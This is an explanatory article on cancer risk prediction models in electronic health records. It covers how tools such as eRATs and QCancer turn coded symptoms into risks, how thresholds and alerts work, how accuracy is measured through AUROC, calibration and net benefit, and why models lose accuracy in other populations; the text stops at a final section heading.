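# AI cancer risk models in electronic health records: validation, monitoring and clinician control

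## What does a cancer risk model do inside a health record?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a clinic or hospital keeps its patients' notes, codes, results and orders. The contents vary, but the British general-practice record is fairly typical. *Impact of cancer outcome data source on the diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a study of ovarian cancer prediction, lists its contents as demographic details, medical history, medicines, laboratory results and specialist referrals. Some of this is structured, such as a haemoglobin result that arrives from the laboratory as a number, or a code for "abdominal pain" that a doctor picks from a menu. The rest is free text that a doctor types during or after a visit. The long-established cancer tools in British practices do not use this free text.

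Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the time of a decision. A common example is a warning that the patient is allergic to a prescribed drug. A cancer risk model is a less certain kind of CDS. It is a formula or trained program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has cancer now or will develop it within a stated number of years.

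General practitioners (GPs) can use such a number because they see too few cancers to learn to judge a 2% risk from experience. Hamilton (2009), in *The CAPER studies*, notes that a full-time GP has about one patient a year with a new diagnosis of each of the four common cancers (breast, lung, colon and prostate) and one with ovarian cancer every five years. Yet almost every day, a patient reports a symptom that could be cancer.

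### One patient, from record to recommendation

The electronic risk assessment tools (eRATs) used in English general practice are a good worked example because their arithmetic is public. The tools run inside SystmOne and EMIS, the record systems of around 80% of English practices, according to *Protocol for a pragmatic cluster randomised controlled trial assessing the clinical effectiveness* (Hamilton, Mounce and colleagues, 2023). The trial, ERICA, supplied eRATs for six cancers: lung, colorectal, oesophago-gastric, bladder, kidney and ovarian.

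A hypothetical 64-year-old man sees his GP in February about abdominal pain, and the GP selects a code for it. Every day the software searches the records of patients aged 40 and over for relevant coded symptoms and blood results from the past year. For this man it finds one feature, the abdominal pain, and converts it into a risk of colorectal cancer.

The conversion rests on research from Exeter, in south-west England. Hamilton, Round and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical features of colorectal cancer before diagnosis*, compared the records of 349 patients with colorectal cancer against those of 1,744 people of the same age, sex and practice who did not have it. Research assistants coded everything in the notes for the two years before diagnosis, without knowing who had cancer. From such counts comes a likelihood ratio: the share of cancer patients with a symptom divided by the share of other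 patients with it. For abdominal pain the ratio is 4.5. The background risk of colorectal cancer in this population is 0.25%, and Bayes' theorem joins the two figures. It works on odds, so the percentage has to become odds first and turn back into a percentage at the end:

0.0025 ÷ 0.9975 × 4.5 = 0.0113, and 0.0113 ÷ 1.0113 = 1.1%.

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with the feature who have the cancer. At a PPV of 1.1%, nothing appears on the GP's screen.

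In May a blood test shows that the man's haemoglobin is 9.6 g/dl, which is marked anaemia. In the Exeter figures, a haemoglobin below 10 carries a risk of 2.3% by itself, so he is now above the eRATs' trigger of 2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 3.1%, so the true risk could be below the trigger.

He also still has the abdominal pain on record, but it would be wrong simply to multiply the two likelihood ratios together, because symptoms are not independent of one another. In lung cancer, for example, coughing up blood carries a risk of 2.4% and weight loss has a likelihood ratio of about 6, so multiplication would put a patient with both at roughly 13%. The published figure for the pair is 9.2%. The Exeter researchers therefore calculated separate values for pairs of symptoms, and for a symptom that brings the patient back a second time (17% for coughing up blood).

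The next time a registered user opens the man's record, a pop-up shows the score. The GP can then open the symptom checker, ask him about weight loss or rectal bleeding, tick any symptoms he reports and get a new score. The software does nothing after that. The GP may review him in the practice, order tests or refer him to a specialist. Hamilton and colleagues state in the trial protocol that this decision belongs to the clinician and the patient.

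All of this depends on the February code. If the GP had typed "tummy pain for three weeks" without picking a code, the software would have counted the man as having no pain. Researchers who work with these records also treat an uncoded symptom as absent. *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people* (Moore, Price and colleagues, 2021) notes that coded data miss up to 30% of patients with a vague symptom such as abdominal pain, and 20% of those with a symptom that points strongly to one cancer. Blood results don't have this problem because they enter the record automatically.

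The Exeter assistants coded every entry in the notes, whereas the installed software has only the codes that busy GPs chose to enter. If GPs mostly code the symptoms that already worry them, patients with a code may be at higher risk than the published percentage, and the tool cannot flag patients without one.

### Where the threshold sits

A threshold is the predicted risk at or above which the software flags a patient. Setting it is a policy choice that no calculation can settle. Of 100 patients with a 2% risk, 98 do not have the cancer, and someone has to decide whether finding the other two justifies testing all 100. Hamilton and colleagues argued in 2005 that a 2% risk justified investigation, but conceded that many people would choose a lower threshold. In 2015, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, lowered its threshold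 for urgent referral from about 5% to 3%.

The eRATs deliberately alert below the risk level at which the guideline recommends referral. Burns, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools* that the 2% trigger leaves the GP room to explore further symptoms first. An alert should therefore lead the GP to ask more questions, and only sometimes to refer.

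Lowering a risk threshold by one percentage point can barely change the number of patients who qualify for investigation, or it can more than double it. Moore and colleagues used the records of 150,921 English patients aged 40 and over to count how many met the criteria for urgent investigation of 11 cancers in 2016. (These are guideline criteria, not eRAT alerts, though much of the underlying research is the same.) At a 3% threshold, 5,682 per 100,000 met the criteria. At 2% the count was 6,156, or 8% more, and at 1% it was 12,932, about 2.3 times the 3% figure. Much of the increase came from cancers of the oesophagus and stomach, which rose from 140 per 100,000 at 3% to 3,342 at 1%. Presumably the common, vague upper-abdominal symptoms carry a risk between 1% and 2%, so a 1% threshold includes everyone who has one.

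### Alerts, worklists and suggested orders

The eRAT pop-up is an alert that appears while the clinician is in the patient's record. *Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration* (Fletcher, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of consultations with at least one eRAT alert ranged from 0.1% to 6% across 13 English practices. Many alerts appeared outside consultations. One practice logged 1,344 alerts during the study, but the researchers could match alerts to only 175 consultations. A major reason was that the pop-up also appears when GPs open records for other tasks, such as paperwork. Several alerts can also appear in one consultation.

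The same scores can be used outside the consultation to produce a worklist, a list of patients filtered or ranked by risk. Staff go through it when they have time and call in those who need a test. *Availability and use of cancer decision-support tools* (Price, Spencer and colleagues, 2019) describes a search function of this kind in the British tools, alongside the prompt and the symptom checker. A worklist would show a nurse the name of the man with the low haemoglobin even if he never came back to the surgery on his own, whereas an alert would appear only when somebody opened his record.

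Software can also prepare the order itself. The American company CancerIQ sells a program that works inside Epic, a hospital record system widely used in the US. *CancerIQ Expands Native Epic Integrations to Automate Cancer Screening and Survivorship* (Pennic, 2026) gives the company's account of how the program works. It pulls family history, earlier biopsies, breast density, medicines and laboratory results from the chart through FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health data. It fills in the risk models before the clinician opens the chart, then checks the patient against guidelines for genetic testing and other services. The clinician reviews the family tree and places any order through the normal ordering screen.

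### Which question the model answers

A risk of "2%" can mean different things in different tools. eRATs estimate the chance that a person with symptoms or abnormal results has cancer now. Other models estimate the chance that a healthy person will develop cancer in the coming years, which helps to decide who should have screening, how often and with what kind of scan. A 2% chance of having cancer now calls for tests soon, while a 2% chance of developing it over ten years may call for nothing beyond routine screening.

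Most published models never reach a clinic. In *Pancreatic Cancer Risk Assessment Tools in Primary Care*, Claridge, Cooke and colleagues (2025) cite a count of 38 models for future pancreatic cancer and 52 for cancer already present. Their own search found five tools that could flag a current pancreatic cancer and had been examined in primary-care studies.

Models can also be used after diagnosis, to help decide what treatment or support a patient needs. For example, a model might estimate the chance of an emergency admission during chemotherapy. Some software for this purpose makes no predictions. *Identifying Longitudinal Trajectories of Quality of Life* (2026) draws on a Northwestern University programme, built into the EHR, that uses cancer outpatients' own reports to monitor and help manage their symptoms.

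### The families of tools

The simplest tools apply guideline rules. Future Health Today, an Australian program, looks for abnormal results such as anaemia, a raised platelet count or a raised prostate-specific antigen, and recommends the follow-up set out in guidelines. Each rule gives a yes or no result, and a clinician can quickly check the rule against the guideline.

Statistical scores based on family history and personal risk factors are mostly used for screening. The Tyrer-Cuzick model estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer from her age, her relatives' cancers, her reproductive history and, in its later version, her breast density. Ohio State University's medical centre has applied it to women who come for routine mammograms. *Knowledge of cancer genetics and attitudes about genetic counseling and testing* (2026) drew its participants from the 8,094 women assessed there after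 screening at elevated risk between July 2022 and September 2024. CanRisk, from the University of Cambridge, similarly estimates the risk of breast and ovarian cancer and can include genetic test results.

eRATs belong with the symptom and blood-test scores, and so does their main British rival, QCancer. The two differ in how their makers built them. An eRAT looks up a value for a feature or a pair of features. QCancer is an equation that gives every input its own weight, and its inputs include background characteristics as well as symptoms: for colorectal cancer, age, sex, smoking, alcohol, diabetes and family history among them. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, describe its origin in a cohort of 2.5 million UK patients. The extra inputs are worth having. In the Exeter data abdominal pain meant a 0.65%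 risk for patients aged 40 to 69 and 2.0% for those of 70 or over, so the average of 1.1% fits neither group well.

In machine learning, a program searches a large set of coded records for combinations of features that separate patients with cancer from the rest, instead of using a short list that a researcher chose in advance. The program may find patterns nobody thought to look for, but a GP who wants to know why a patient scored 4% may get no short answer. *Machine Learning for Risk Prediction of Oesophago-Gastric Cancer in Primary Care* (2022) compared machine learning models with the existing risk tools.

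Image scores use the mammogram as input. Mirai, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates breast cancer risk over the next five years, even when a radiologist finds nothing wrong on the image. Large language models can process the free text that eRATs leave out. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained one, Woollie, on patient data that included radiologists' written reports, and used it to identify patients whose cancer had progressed. In principle, a language model would catch the uncoded "tummy pain", but it would still miss pain that the doctor never wrote down.

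Real products mix these families. C the Signs, a British tool, combines NICE's rules with an AI model that Claridge and colleagues could only list as "unnamed".

### How many clinics have them

Fewer GP practices use cancer risk assessment tools than the tools' age would suggest. Every practice in England received the paper version in 2012, as mouse mats and flipcharts, and electronic versions followed in 2013. When Price and colleagues surveyed UK practices in 2017, 18.5% had an electronic cancer tool switched on. In 16.7% of practices, at least one GP had a paper or electronic tool and was likely to use it. These figures are rough because only about one GP in ten answered the survey. Practices using the SystmOne record system had no such tool available at the time, but even where the software was available, only about a third of practices had activated it.

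Later figures are hard to compare. In 2020, Kostopoulou and colleagues found that 47 of 157 GPs (30%) had a risk calculator in their record system, but these GPs had volunteered for a study of risk calculators. In 2023, Hamilton and colleagues estimated that at least one person had used an electronic tool in about 12% of English practices. This last measure is the strictest and probably the most informative, because it counts use.

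The available US figures come from vendors. CancerIQ claims more than 60 health systems, 275 clinic locations and a reach of roughly 1 in 10 patients nationwide. The 275 clinics seem unlikely to treat a tenth of the country, so the last figure most likely counts everyone those health systems serve, not just the people the software has scored.

### How a recommendation goes wrong

A model's risk estimate can be wrong from the start for a clinician's patients, because the model reflects the disease rates and coding habits of the place where it was built. *Decision support tools for pancreatic cancer detection* (2026) applied two British tools and one Australian algorithm to Australian general-practice records, and none of them reliably identified the patients who had pancreatic cancer.

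A risk estimate that was once accurate can also become outdated as patients, data or care change, which is called drift. The Exeter colorectal figures describe patients diagnosed in one English city between 1998 and 2002, when national bowel screening was still being piloted. Screening now finds some of these cancers before they cause symptoms, which may well have changed the cancer risk for a 64-year-old man with low haemoglobin. The GP cannot see any drift on the screen, because the pop-up still shows 2.3%.

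Doctors can also misuse a sound risk estimate. The man's low haemoglobin stays in the twelve-month window after his GP has dealt with it, so the alert can return when the colonoscopy is already booked. GPs described such alerts to Burns and colleagues. A doctor who has dismissed several of them may then dismiss a new one. Conversely, a doctor may take the absence of an alert as reassurance about a patient whose symptoms nobody coded.

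## How is the accuracy of a risk model measured?

To measure a risk model's accuracy, researchers run the finished model on a large group of patients whose outcomes they know and compare its estimates with the number who had cancer. They need a large group because one patient's outcome can't show whether an estimate was right. If the model gives a man a 2.3% risk of colorectal cancer and he turns out not to have it, the estimate may still have been accurate.

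In an illustrative population of 100,000 adults, 100 develop pancreatic cancer within a year. A model scores everyone, and the software flags the 2,000 people with the highest scores, the top 2%. A random 2% of the population would include two of the cancers on average. The model's lift is how many times more common the cancer is among flagged people than in the whole population. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (Park, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a preprint led from Columbia University in New York, reports a lift of 8.54 for its baseline model at this 2% cut-off. With that lift, the 2,000 flagged people would include about 17 of the 100 who develop the cancer.

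| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17 (true positives, TP) | 1,983 (false positives, FP) | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 83 (false negatives, FN) | 97,917 (true negatives, TN) | 98,000 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Several common measures are simply ratios of these cells:

- Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the model flags: TP ÷ (TP + FN) = 17 ÷ 100 = 17%.
- Specificity, the share of people without cancer whom it leaves alone: TN ÷ (TN + FP) = 97,917 ÷ 99,900 = 98%.
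- PPV, here for the whole flagged group: TP ÷ (TP + FP) = 17 ÷ 2,000 = 0.85%.
- Lift: PPV ÷ the rate in the whole population = 0.85% ÷ 0.1% = 8.5.

A lift of 8.5 and a PPV of 0.85% describe the same result. Vendors would probably advertise the lift, but a doctor who has to explain the flag to patients needs the PPV, because about 117 of every 118 flagged people will not develop the cancer. The percentage of correct classifications is a worse guide than either. It is 97.9% here, but software that flagged nobody would score 99.9%.

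The figure of 8.54 is uncertain. It appears in the preprint's discussion, but the results table lists 10.2 (95% confidence interval 7.97 to 12.5) for the baseline model at the same 2%. At 10.2, the model would find 20 cancers instead of 17, with a PPV of 1.0%.

### Ranking patients: AUROC

All of those figures depend on where the software draws the line. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than one without it:

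AUROC = pairs in which the patient with cancer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one patient with cancer and one without.

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one person with cancer and one without, in which the person with cancer gets the higher risk score. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. The 100,000 adults, 100 with cancer and 99,900 without, make nearly 10 million such pairs. The baseline pancreatic model had an AUROC of 0.70, so the person with cancer would score higher in about 7 million of them.

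A model can have a high AUROC but a very low PPV when the cancer is rare. Suppose 100 people in a population of 100,000 have the cancer, and a model with an AUROC of about 0.96 finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. That produces 9,990 false alarms, so the PPV is 0.89%.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the predicted risks, not their size. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often choose more extensive surgery when the estimated risk is at least 10%. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no woman's risk could reach 10%, so clinicians using that threshold would not choose more extensive surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer.

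Some researchers conclude that AUROC is misleading for rare diseases and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that AUROC properly measures how well a model ranks patients with the disease above those without it. They object that the area under the precision-recall curve depends on how common the disease is and ignores true negatives, which matter because these patients are spared unnecessary tests. They also argue that no AUROC value is high enough to show that a model is useful. That seems right, because AUROC doesn't measure what happens to patients after the model flags them.

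### Are the percentages right? Calibration

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. The crudest check is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio:

O:E = number of patients who had the outcome ÷ sum of all the predicted risks.

Suppose the pancreatic model had given each of its 2,000 flagged people a risk of 2%. Those predictions add up to 40 cancers, but only 17 occurred, so the O:E ratio in this group is about 0.43 and the model overestimates risk more than twofold. This overestimate does not change the sensitivity, PPV, lift or AUROC. Conversely, a model that gave all 100,000 people a risk of 0.1% would have a perfect O:E ratio but could not rank them by risk.

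Two further figures come from fitting a line between predicted and observed risk on the log-odds scale:

logit(observed risk) = α + β × logit(predicted risk), where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

The intercept, α, should be 0. A positive value means that the model underestimates risk on average, and a negative value means that it overestimates. The slope, β, should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of 0, for example, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an observed rate of 80%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a rate of 20%. Overfitting typically causes this, because a model that has fitted chance patterns in its training data makes predictions that are too extreme for new patients.

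Van Calster and colleagues tested the ADNEX model on data from 894 women who entered a study between 2015 and 2019, after the model's developers had finished collecting their own data. Of these women, 434 had a malignant tumour, while the model predicted about 353, an O:E ratio of 1.23. The slope was 0.93, close to ideal, but the intercept was 0.81, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A woman with a predicted risk of 10% would therefore have had an actual risk near 20%. The risk can thus be twice the prediction at the level where the surgeon has to decide, even when the total number of tumours is only 23% higher than predicted.

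Published calibration intercepts are not always comparable. Van Calster and colleagues fix the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept, whereas *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* estimates both together. The two methods give different intercepts whenever the slope is not 1.

The fullest check is a calibration plot, which plots the observed rate against the predicted risk. A well-calibrated model follows the diagonal. The plot can show that a model overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones, which a single average would miss. However, it requires many patients. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without. At one pancreatic cancer per 1,000 adults a year, 200,000 people would have to be followed for a year to get 200 cases.

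Poor calibration changes who gets treated. The same 2019 paper describes a test of two heart-disease models on 2 million British patients. Their AUROCs were almost identical, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score. QRISK2 was well calibrated and put 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 above the 20% treatment threshold. The Framingham version overestimated risk and put 206 above it. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would have nearly doubled the number of men offered treatment.

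### Is it worth acting? Net benefit

None of these measures weighs a cancer found against a false alarm. Net benefit does, and it takes the weight from the threshold. The derivation in *Decision curve analysis revisited* starts with a patient whose risk is p. Call the gain from acting on a real case P and the loss from acting on a healthy person L. Acting is worthwhile if p × P is greater than (1 − p) × L. The two sides are equal at the threshold t, which gives t ÷ (1 − t) = L ÷ P. Someone who would act at a 5% risk but no lower is therefore treating a missed disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out. The score follows directly:

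Net benefit = TP ÷ N − (FP ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t), where N is the number of people.

For the pancreatic model, suppose first that doctors and patients think further testing is worthwhile at a cancer risk of 0.5%. Each false alarm then offsets 0.005 ÷ 0.995, or 1/199, of the benefit of finding one cancer. The 1,983 false alarms offset about 10 of the 17 cancers found, leaving a net benefit of +7 per 100,000 people. A test that found seven cancers per 100,000 people with no false alarms would have the same net benefit.

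If the follow-up test is more burdensome, so that acting is worthwhile only when the risk of cancer is at least 2%, each false alarm counts as 1/49 of a cancer found. The 1,983 false alarms then offset about 40 cancers found, and the net benefit is −23 per 100,000. With the higher lift of 10.2, it is still about −20. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so in either case the hospital would do better to switch the software off. At a 1% threshold, the net benefit is −3 with a lift of 8.54 and just above zero with 10.2.

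Net benefit is positive whenever the PPV of the flagged group is higher than the threshold t, so the break-even threshold here is 0.85%. The hypothetical model with the AUROC of 0.96 has a net benefit of +40 at a 0.5% threshold, much better than the baseline model. At a 2% threshold, its net benefit is −114, much worse than the baseline model, because it flags five times as many people.

These calculations keep the flagged group the same and change only the value placed on a false alarm. A decision curve, the usual way of presenting net benefit, also changes the predicted risk at which people are flagged. At t = 2%, it would count only people whose predicted risk was at least 2%, a smaller group. If the predictions are well calibrated, everyone in that group has a risk worth acting on, and on average the net benefit cannot fall below zero. Miscalibration can make the model harmful. If it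 predicts a 2% risk for people whose true risk is 0.85%, it flags all 2,000 and the net benefit is −23.

The comparison with flagging everyone matters too. Testing all 100,000 adults would score −402 at a 0.5% threshold, so nobody would propose it. Flagging everyone is a serious option among the ADNEX patients, about half of whom had cancer. At a 10% threshold, the model correctly identified 414 malignant tumours with 164 false alarms, a net benefit of 0.44 per woman. More extensive surgery for all 894 women would have scored 0.43, so the model, which had an AUROC of 0.91, was slightly better at that threshold.

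Net benefit is also limited, because it counts all 17 cancers in the pancreatic model's favor, even if doctors would have found some of them just as early without it or could not cure them when found. The table of counts doesn't show whether any of the 17 were such cases.

### EHR models against screening criteria

Park and colleagues tested whether a model based on health records identifies future cancer patients better than the criteria doctors already use. They used data from All of Us, a US research programme whose volunteers share health records, survey answers and, in many cases, DNA. The final sample had about 38,000 people with cancer and 210,000 without. They trained a model for each of eight cancers with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The models used about 27,000 features, all of them recorded diagnoses and other conditions. The researchers left out age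 and sex to test how well the conditions alone predict cancer.

For a fair comparison, they set each model to flag the same share of people as the criterion it was competing with.

| Cancer | Existing criterion | Share flagged | Lift, criterion | Lift, EHR model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | Age 40–74 | 64% | 1.32 | 1.44 |
| Colorectal | Age 45 and over | 64% | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| Lung | Smoking history and age 50–80 | 23% | 2.59 | 2.89 |
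| Prostate | Age 55–69 | 30% | 1.84 | 2.95 |
| Liver | Hepatitis B or C, or cirrhosis | 3% | 15.9 | 22.2 |
| Pancreas | Inherited mutation | 1% | 4.71 | 15.3 |
| Pancreas | Family history of pancreatic cancer | 2% | 4.12 | 10.2 |
| Stomach | Family history of stomach cancer | 1% | 6.64 | 4.43 |

According to the abstract, the models achieve a three- to six-fold higher concentration of cancers than traditional risk factors. This is true for some comparisons with mutations or family history. Compared with the age and smoking criteria that define screening for breast, colorectal and lung cancer, the models achieved a concentration that was about a tenth higher or no higher.

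However, lift is a poor measure for those rows, because a group that contains 64% of the population cannot have a lift above 1.56, even if it contains every cancer. Sensitivity, which is the lift multiplied by the share flagged, is more useful here. The breast model finds 92% of cancers, compared with 84% for the age rule. That gain would be worthwhile if it were real, but there is reason to doubt it, as explained below. The lung model finds 66%, compared with 60%.

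The pancreatic cancer results are more interesting because there is no standard screening programme for that cancer. Mutation carriers made up 1% of the population and included about 5% of the cancers, while a group of the same size selected using the model included about 15%. Flagging everyone who met either criterion covered 3% of the population and caught only about 20% of the cancers.

Park and colleagues also tested two foundation models, which are large models that learn general patterns from whole patient histories before being adapted to a particular prediction. One of them, MOTOR, reached an AUROC of 0.85 for pancreatic cancer three years before diagnosis, compared with 0.73 for an XGBoost model with drugs, procedures and demographics added. MOTOR also used laboratory results, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the method. The paper gives no lift figures for either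 foundation model.

### How study design inflates the results

Leakage from the diagnostic work-up can raise a model's AUROC, sensitivity and lift all at once. For example, a doctor who suspects pancreatic cancer orders a scan, and the diagnosis enters the record a few weeks later. A model trained on such records will learn that the scan predicts cancer. The prediction is correct, but it relies on the doctor's existing suspicion, so in the clinic the alert would arrive after the doctor had already acted.

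Symptoms recorded just before diagnosis can also make a model seem more useful than it is. Jaundice two weeks before diagnosis, for example, is a sign of pancreatic cancer, but doctors can recognise it without software. A model whose accuracy depends on records from those last two weeks gives patients little extra time for treatment.

The usual remedy is a gap. Park and colleagues discarded everything from the 12 months before each diagnosis, and repeated the analysis with a three-year gap. The AUROC for pancreatic cancer slipped from 0.70 to 0.66 and for breast cancer from 0.81 to 0.79. (For stomach cancer it rose, from 0.59 to 0.64, which is probably noise in a small group.)

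Even with a three-year gap, the breast cancer model's strongest predictors included "carcinoma in situ of the breast", an early, non-invasive form of the disease, and "acquired absence of breast", which usually means a mastectomy. Some women with these codes had presumably been treated for cancer elsewhere before the first cancer code appeared in this record, so the model was credited with predicting a disease that doctors had already treated. Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem with diagnosis dates in coded data. It casts doubt on the 92%, and perhaps on the breast model's lift of 21.6 when it flagged only 0.4% of people.

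The choice of people without cancer can also affect measured accuracy. The study cut cancer patients' records 12 months before diagnosis. It cut other people's records 24 months before their last recorded condition, to avoid including people with undiagnosed cancer. This precaution is sensible, but the two groups' records then end at different kinds of moment, and a flexible model may detect the difference. A hospital cannot apply either rule, because it has to score everyone today without knowing who will be diagnosed or when. The study also excluded anyone with fewer than five recorded conditions, so it does not show how well the models would work for people who rarely see a doctor.

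Case-control studies can distort some measures of accuracy because cancer is much more common in their samples than in the population. Suppose a researcher takes the 100 people with pancreatic cancer and matches each to one person without it. The model still flags 17 of the cancer patients and about 2% of the others, which is now two people. The PPV in this sample is 17 ÷ 19, or 89%, although the model's PPV in the population is 0.85%. This sampling doesn't affect sensitivity and specificity if the controls fairly represent people without cancer. It does distort PPV, calibration and net benefit unless the researcher adjusts for the true cancer rate, as the Exeter team behind the eRATs did using Bayes' theorem. Matching on age also prevents age from separating the two groups, so the study's AUROC cannot show how well a model that includes age would rank ordinary patients.

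Developers sometimes copy cancer cases or remove healthy people from the training data so that cancers make up a larger share of what the model learns from. The resulting model gives risks that are far too high until someone corrects them.

### From internal test to trial

A model's performance on the patients it was trained on is the weakest evidence of its accuracy, because an overfitted model does best there. An internal test holds some patients back from training. Park and colleagues, for instance, used five-fold cross-validation. They split the sample into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had been the test set. This exposes overfitting but misses other faults, because the test patients come from the same clinics and their records have the same coding errors. The average predicted risk will also match the observed rate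 almost automatically, as Van Calster and colleagues noted in 2019, so an internal test gives little evidence of whether the predicted risks will be too high or too low elsewhere.

External validation tests the finished model on patients from a later period or from other places. A later period at the same hospital is an easier test than another site, because the software and coding habits may not have changed much. Using two databases does not guarantee external validation. Park and colleagues had records from Columbia's medical centre and from All of Us, but they trained MOTOR from scratch on each, so they did not test a finished model from one database on the other.

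The next step is a silent run, in which the model scores live patients but the software hides its output from clinicians. Live records are less tidy than research databases. For example, a diagnosis code may carry the date of the visit but reach the system a week later, so a model that depends on it would look more accurate on archived data than in live use. A silent run can also show how many alerts a clinic would get per day.

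Only a trial can show whether using a model improves patients' outcomes. Accurate predictions do not guarantee this, and van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues explain how a model can even harm patients while its predictions remain accurate. For example, a model may predict a poor outcome for certain patients, whose doctors then withhold a treatment that would have helped. The patients do badly, as predicted, so the model keeps its good discrimination and calibration. Comparing them with patients whose doctors did not see the model's predictions would reveal the harm.

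### What the checklists ask for

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist of what a paper on a prediction model should report. Researchers should state the model's intended use, the dates and sources of the data, how and when they measured each predictor, how they handled missing data, any rebalancing of cases, and the model's performance with confidence intervals, including in important subgroups. They should also supply the full formula or code, or state the restrictions on access to it, so that others can test the model. TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a bad study can comply with every item by describing its faults honestly. For later stages, the DECIDE-AI guideline covers early use in clinics and CONSORT-AI covers trials.

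*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge the study itself, with 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. The two sets are separate because a careful test can give trustworthy figures for a badly built model. Several questions cover the distortions described above. Readers check whether each predictor was available when the clinician would use the model, and whether the interval between predictors and outcome was appropriate. If the developers rebalanced the data, readers also check whether they corrected the predictions afterwards and tested the model on data with the natural balance.

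Park and colleagues' study would get a mixed assessment under PROBAST+AI. It avoids testing on the training patients, and its 12-month gap excludes much of the diagnostic work-up. However, the breast codes raise doubts about how it defined the outcome, and volunteers with at least five recorded conditions may not represent the public. PROBAST+AI also covers whether researchers evaluated calibration, discrimination and net benefit. The main text of the preprint reports AUROC and lift but not calibration or net benefit, though Park and colleagues plan to simulate false alarms and follow-up tests at different thresholds. Without calibration results, a hospital can use the lift to work out how many cancers a flag might catch, but it cannot tell whether a patient given a 2% risk by the model really has that risk.

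## Does a model stay accurate in other hospitals and other groups of patients?

A risk model usually loses some accuracy when a hospital applies it to patients unlike those in its training data, and the loss can be large. Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, trained a model on the hospital diagnoses of 6.2 million people in Denmark, 23,985 of whom had pancreatic cancer. It takes a patient's diagnosis codes in date order and estimates the risk of pancreatic cancer within three years. Its AUROC was 0.879 on Danish patients held back from training. When the researchers ran the same model on the records of about 3 million US veterans, translating the diagnosis codes but changing nothing else, the AUROC fell to 0.710.

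Training the same kind of model from scratch on the veterans' records raised the AUROC to 0.775, which recovered less than half of the loss. This may be partly because the veterans' data contained fewer than 4,000 cancer cases. Zheng, Khan and colleagues later trained a model on 19,426 cases among veterans and found that adding medicines to the diagnoses improved it significantly (*Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, 2025).

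The AUROC covers everyone, but a surveillance programme would scan only the people with the highest scores. Among the top 0.1%, the Danish model's lift was 105 in Denmark and 57 in the veterans, and the retrained model's was 80. The lift of 57 may overstate how useful the model would be, because some of it comes from codes, such as jaundice, that doctors enter shortly before the diagnosis. Placido and colleagues estimate that 320 of the 1,000 highest-risk people over 50 in a population of a million would develop the cancer. When they trained the model without the last three months of codes before diagnosis, the estimate fell to about 70.

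### Why models fail to transfer

Differences in how diagnoses are recorded probably explain much of the Danish model's trouble. The Danish patients had a median of 22 diagnosis codes over 23 years, while the veterans had 188 over 12 years, or very roughly one code a year against 16. The Danish registry covers hospital contacts but not GP visits, whereas the veterans' records include primary care. A Danish code for abdominal pain therefore means that the pain led to a hospital visit, but a veteran may just have mentioned it at a routine appointment. Placido and colleagues also suspect that billing affects which codes American clinicians enter, and they note that veterans' histories have gaps because people join and leave their health system. The populations also differ by sex, with men making up half of the Danish patients and 86% of the veterans.

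Some researchers try to make models less dependent on particular codes. *PANCDetect* describes a pancreatic cancer model that uses a language model to turn the written description of each code into a list of numbers, so that codes with similar meanings get similar numbers. This should help when two hospitals use different codes for the same illness, but it cannot help when one hospital codes a symptom and the other records it only in free text. The developers trained the model on MarketScan, an American database of insurance claims, and tested it on patients from the University of Michigan and a research network in Florida.

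Blood results may transfer better than codes, because a haemoglobin of 9.6 g/dl means much the same in any laboratory. *Evaluation of a prediction model for colorectal cancer* tested an Israeli blood-count algorithm on 2.5 million British records. The algorithm separated patients with and without cancer almost as well as a British score that also uses symptoms, and its estimated PPV at a high cut-off was 8.8%. But accuracy still depends on which patients doctors choose to test. If one clinic tests only patients who seem ill and another tests everyone at an annual check-up, a model trained on the first clinic's data will have had few examples of the kind of healthy people it will score at the second.

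Access to care also changes what a symptom indicates. Where people wait months to see a doctor, patients who report weight loss are likely to be sicker than those who report it where they can get an appointment the same week. The PPV also falls where the cancer is rarer.

### The QCancer successor across the UK

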